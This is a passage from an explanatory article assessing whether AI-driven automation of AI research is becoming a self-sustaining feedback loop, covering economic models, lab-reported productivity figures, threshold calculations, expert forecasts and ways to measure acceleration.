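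Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with parts of the data left out and with other ways of measuring prices. The alternative model consistently indicated complements. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, the simpler model gave 0.89, which is below 1 and so on the complements side, but too close to 1 to distinguish from it. Their statement that the results were qualitatively similar every time therefore isn't quite true.

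That consistency is less impressive than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant share would not change their estimates of σ, but a share that changed over time could distort both. The alternative model is more vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in every year, and they admit that its estimate "could be badly wrong".

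The two models differ on whether small experiments are good enough. If researchers can reliably use them to predict what will work in a large model, choosing experiments well can make up for a shortage of chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. In the alternative model, a fixed ability to do this would not sustain the loop, because it only raises the starting number of useful experiments. AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

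### Growth spurts and training times

Even a self-sustaining loop may not last, because AI systems are likely to improve some parts of AI development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a spurt followed by a stall. As in Amdahl's law, if AI nearly eliminates a step that accounts for half of a model's computation, the whole process becomes at most twice as efficient. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, has found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, but a useful loop needs many such gains or much larger ones.

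The time between generations limits the loop too. Training runs can take three months or more, though companies can also keep improving a model after its initial training. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much this matters. He uses a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which tells how many people each patient infects:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

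Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability raises research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system. σ measures how quickly progress gets harder, and is different from the σ in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If a one-point gain could raise productivity by 12%, half of that reached the next system, and each point made further progress 4% harder, *R* would be 1.5. The effect of a small improvement would then grow from one development cycle to the next, whereas it would die away if *R* were below 1.

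Extra staff and chips speed up Burtsev's loop only to a point. With an *R* of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however much research the company does in between. This speed limit is like the one in Ord's theorem, and it still allows very fast growth.

Burtsev also shows that rapid progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. A company could progress quickly because it bought more chips, even with *R* below 1, and *R* could pass 1 months before anyone noticed unusual acceleration. The loop can also run through several companies. If two similar laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined *R* is 1.1, although neither could sustain the loop alone.

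### What do the laboratories report?

Most of the evidence on how far AI has taken over AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Cunningham and colleagues have collected many of the figures, as have Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Research work at Anthropic that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
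| Merged code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 90% in November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of how much Claude multiplies their productivity | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own gain from AI | 1.4–2 times | METR survey |
| AI agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research | 5.7 in November 2026 | OpenAI |
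| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding agents | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Rate of improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |

"Leads" means that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The striking rise to 26% shows who does the work, not how fast the field moves. The share would be just as high if Claude worked no faster than the people it replaced. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since an AI system can write a lot of code that nobody needs. OpenAI's two figures measure how much effort goes in. They suggest that the company finds its agents useful, because it could have used the chips for something else.

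People also judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. The tools have improved a great deal since, but Cunningham and colleagues still consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

The last row of the table is the best evidence of acceleration, because it concerns results and comes from an outside organization. METR thinks that Anthropic's internal AI systems are probably contributing to the faster improvement. However, the evidence covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's computing power grew over the same period. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies that it had not yet done so.

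Results on real research tasks are less impressive. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### Choosing what to work on

People still choose the direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. AI systems are improving at these choices too. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

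*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that improve themselves or their own output. Nearly all describe systems that improve against a fixed standard, usually with a person checking the outcome. Very few describe systems that produce, check and adopt their own changes without human review.

In a survey, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is less reliable where it can't. For example, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. A system that judges its own work can confirm its own mistakes. The survey can't show what happens inside the leading laboratories, because they publish only part of their work.

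This affects AI research less than most fields, because researchers can measure whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computing. Chan and colleagues argue that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028, but that an AI agent working on AI can create its own data by changing a program and measuring the result.

If the loop relies only on such measurable gains, other abilities could still improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks such as coding and mathematics than in everything the economy needs. An AI system could then become very good at making AI systems efficient while remaining mediocre at the work it was meant to do.

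### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether the loop is already self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better software

The loop is self-sustaining if the product of three factors is above 1: the return to research, the gain in research productivity from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from more efficient software. This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability and a value of 1 for the return to research. Based on past data, the index seems to rise by about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Each extra point on the index therefore has to make AI research at least 1/6.5,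 or about 15%, more productive.

They compared this with the record since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity rose by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

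The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The table repeats the calculation across Ho and Whitfill's range for that return, 1.2 to 1.9, with twofold and fourfold productivity gains.

| Return to research | Product if AI doubled productivity | Product if AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and it uses a productivity figure that is probably too high. The true products may be lower still, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast does not run four times as many experiments. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, so if recent models added much more per point than earlier ones, the current figure could be closer to 1 than the table shows.

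Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Their paper carries weight because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It is not fully independent support, though, since two of its authors had commented on Cunningham and colleagues' draft. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and some of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

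### What do researchers expect?

In its late 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. A little over half of those who answered gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, and about three in ten considered it likely. They answered before AI agents could do much research.

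In August 2025 METR published forecasts of a milder acceleration, in which the growth rate of effective compute triples by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. The forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because a system that can build its successor might not do so any faster than people would have.

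### How would we know?

A company could test whether AI research is speeding itself up by keeping its staff and chips constant and measuring how fast its software improves. If efficiency tripled in the first year, quadrupled in the second and rose sixfold in the third, the feedback loop would be sustaining itself. If the yearly gains shrank from 3 times to 2.5 and then 2, it would be fading. No company in a race will do this. Staff at the leading laboratories has been growing two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so faster progress could come from either of these rather than from the loop.

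A randomized trial would be more practical. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, keep team sizes and computing budgets equal, and compare how much each team improves a training method. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point lead on the index would have to make the better-equipped teams 15% more productive to meet the threshold. That difference would be hard to detect, but if the models were five points apart, those teams would have to be twice as productive, which would be easier to detect.

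A single trial would not be enough, because the gain per point may rise as AI takes over more tasks or fall as computing becomes the bottleneck. Burtsev recommends tracking, over successive development cycles, how much AI improvements raise research productivity, how much of the benefit reaches the next system, how long each cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Because companies learn from one another, measuring only one could also miss a feedback loop that runs through several.

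Companies could supply much of the missing information without a trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on the cost of running the agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures.
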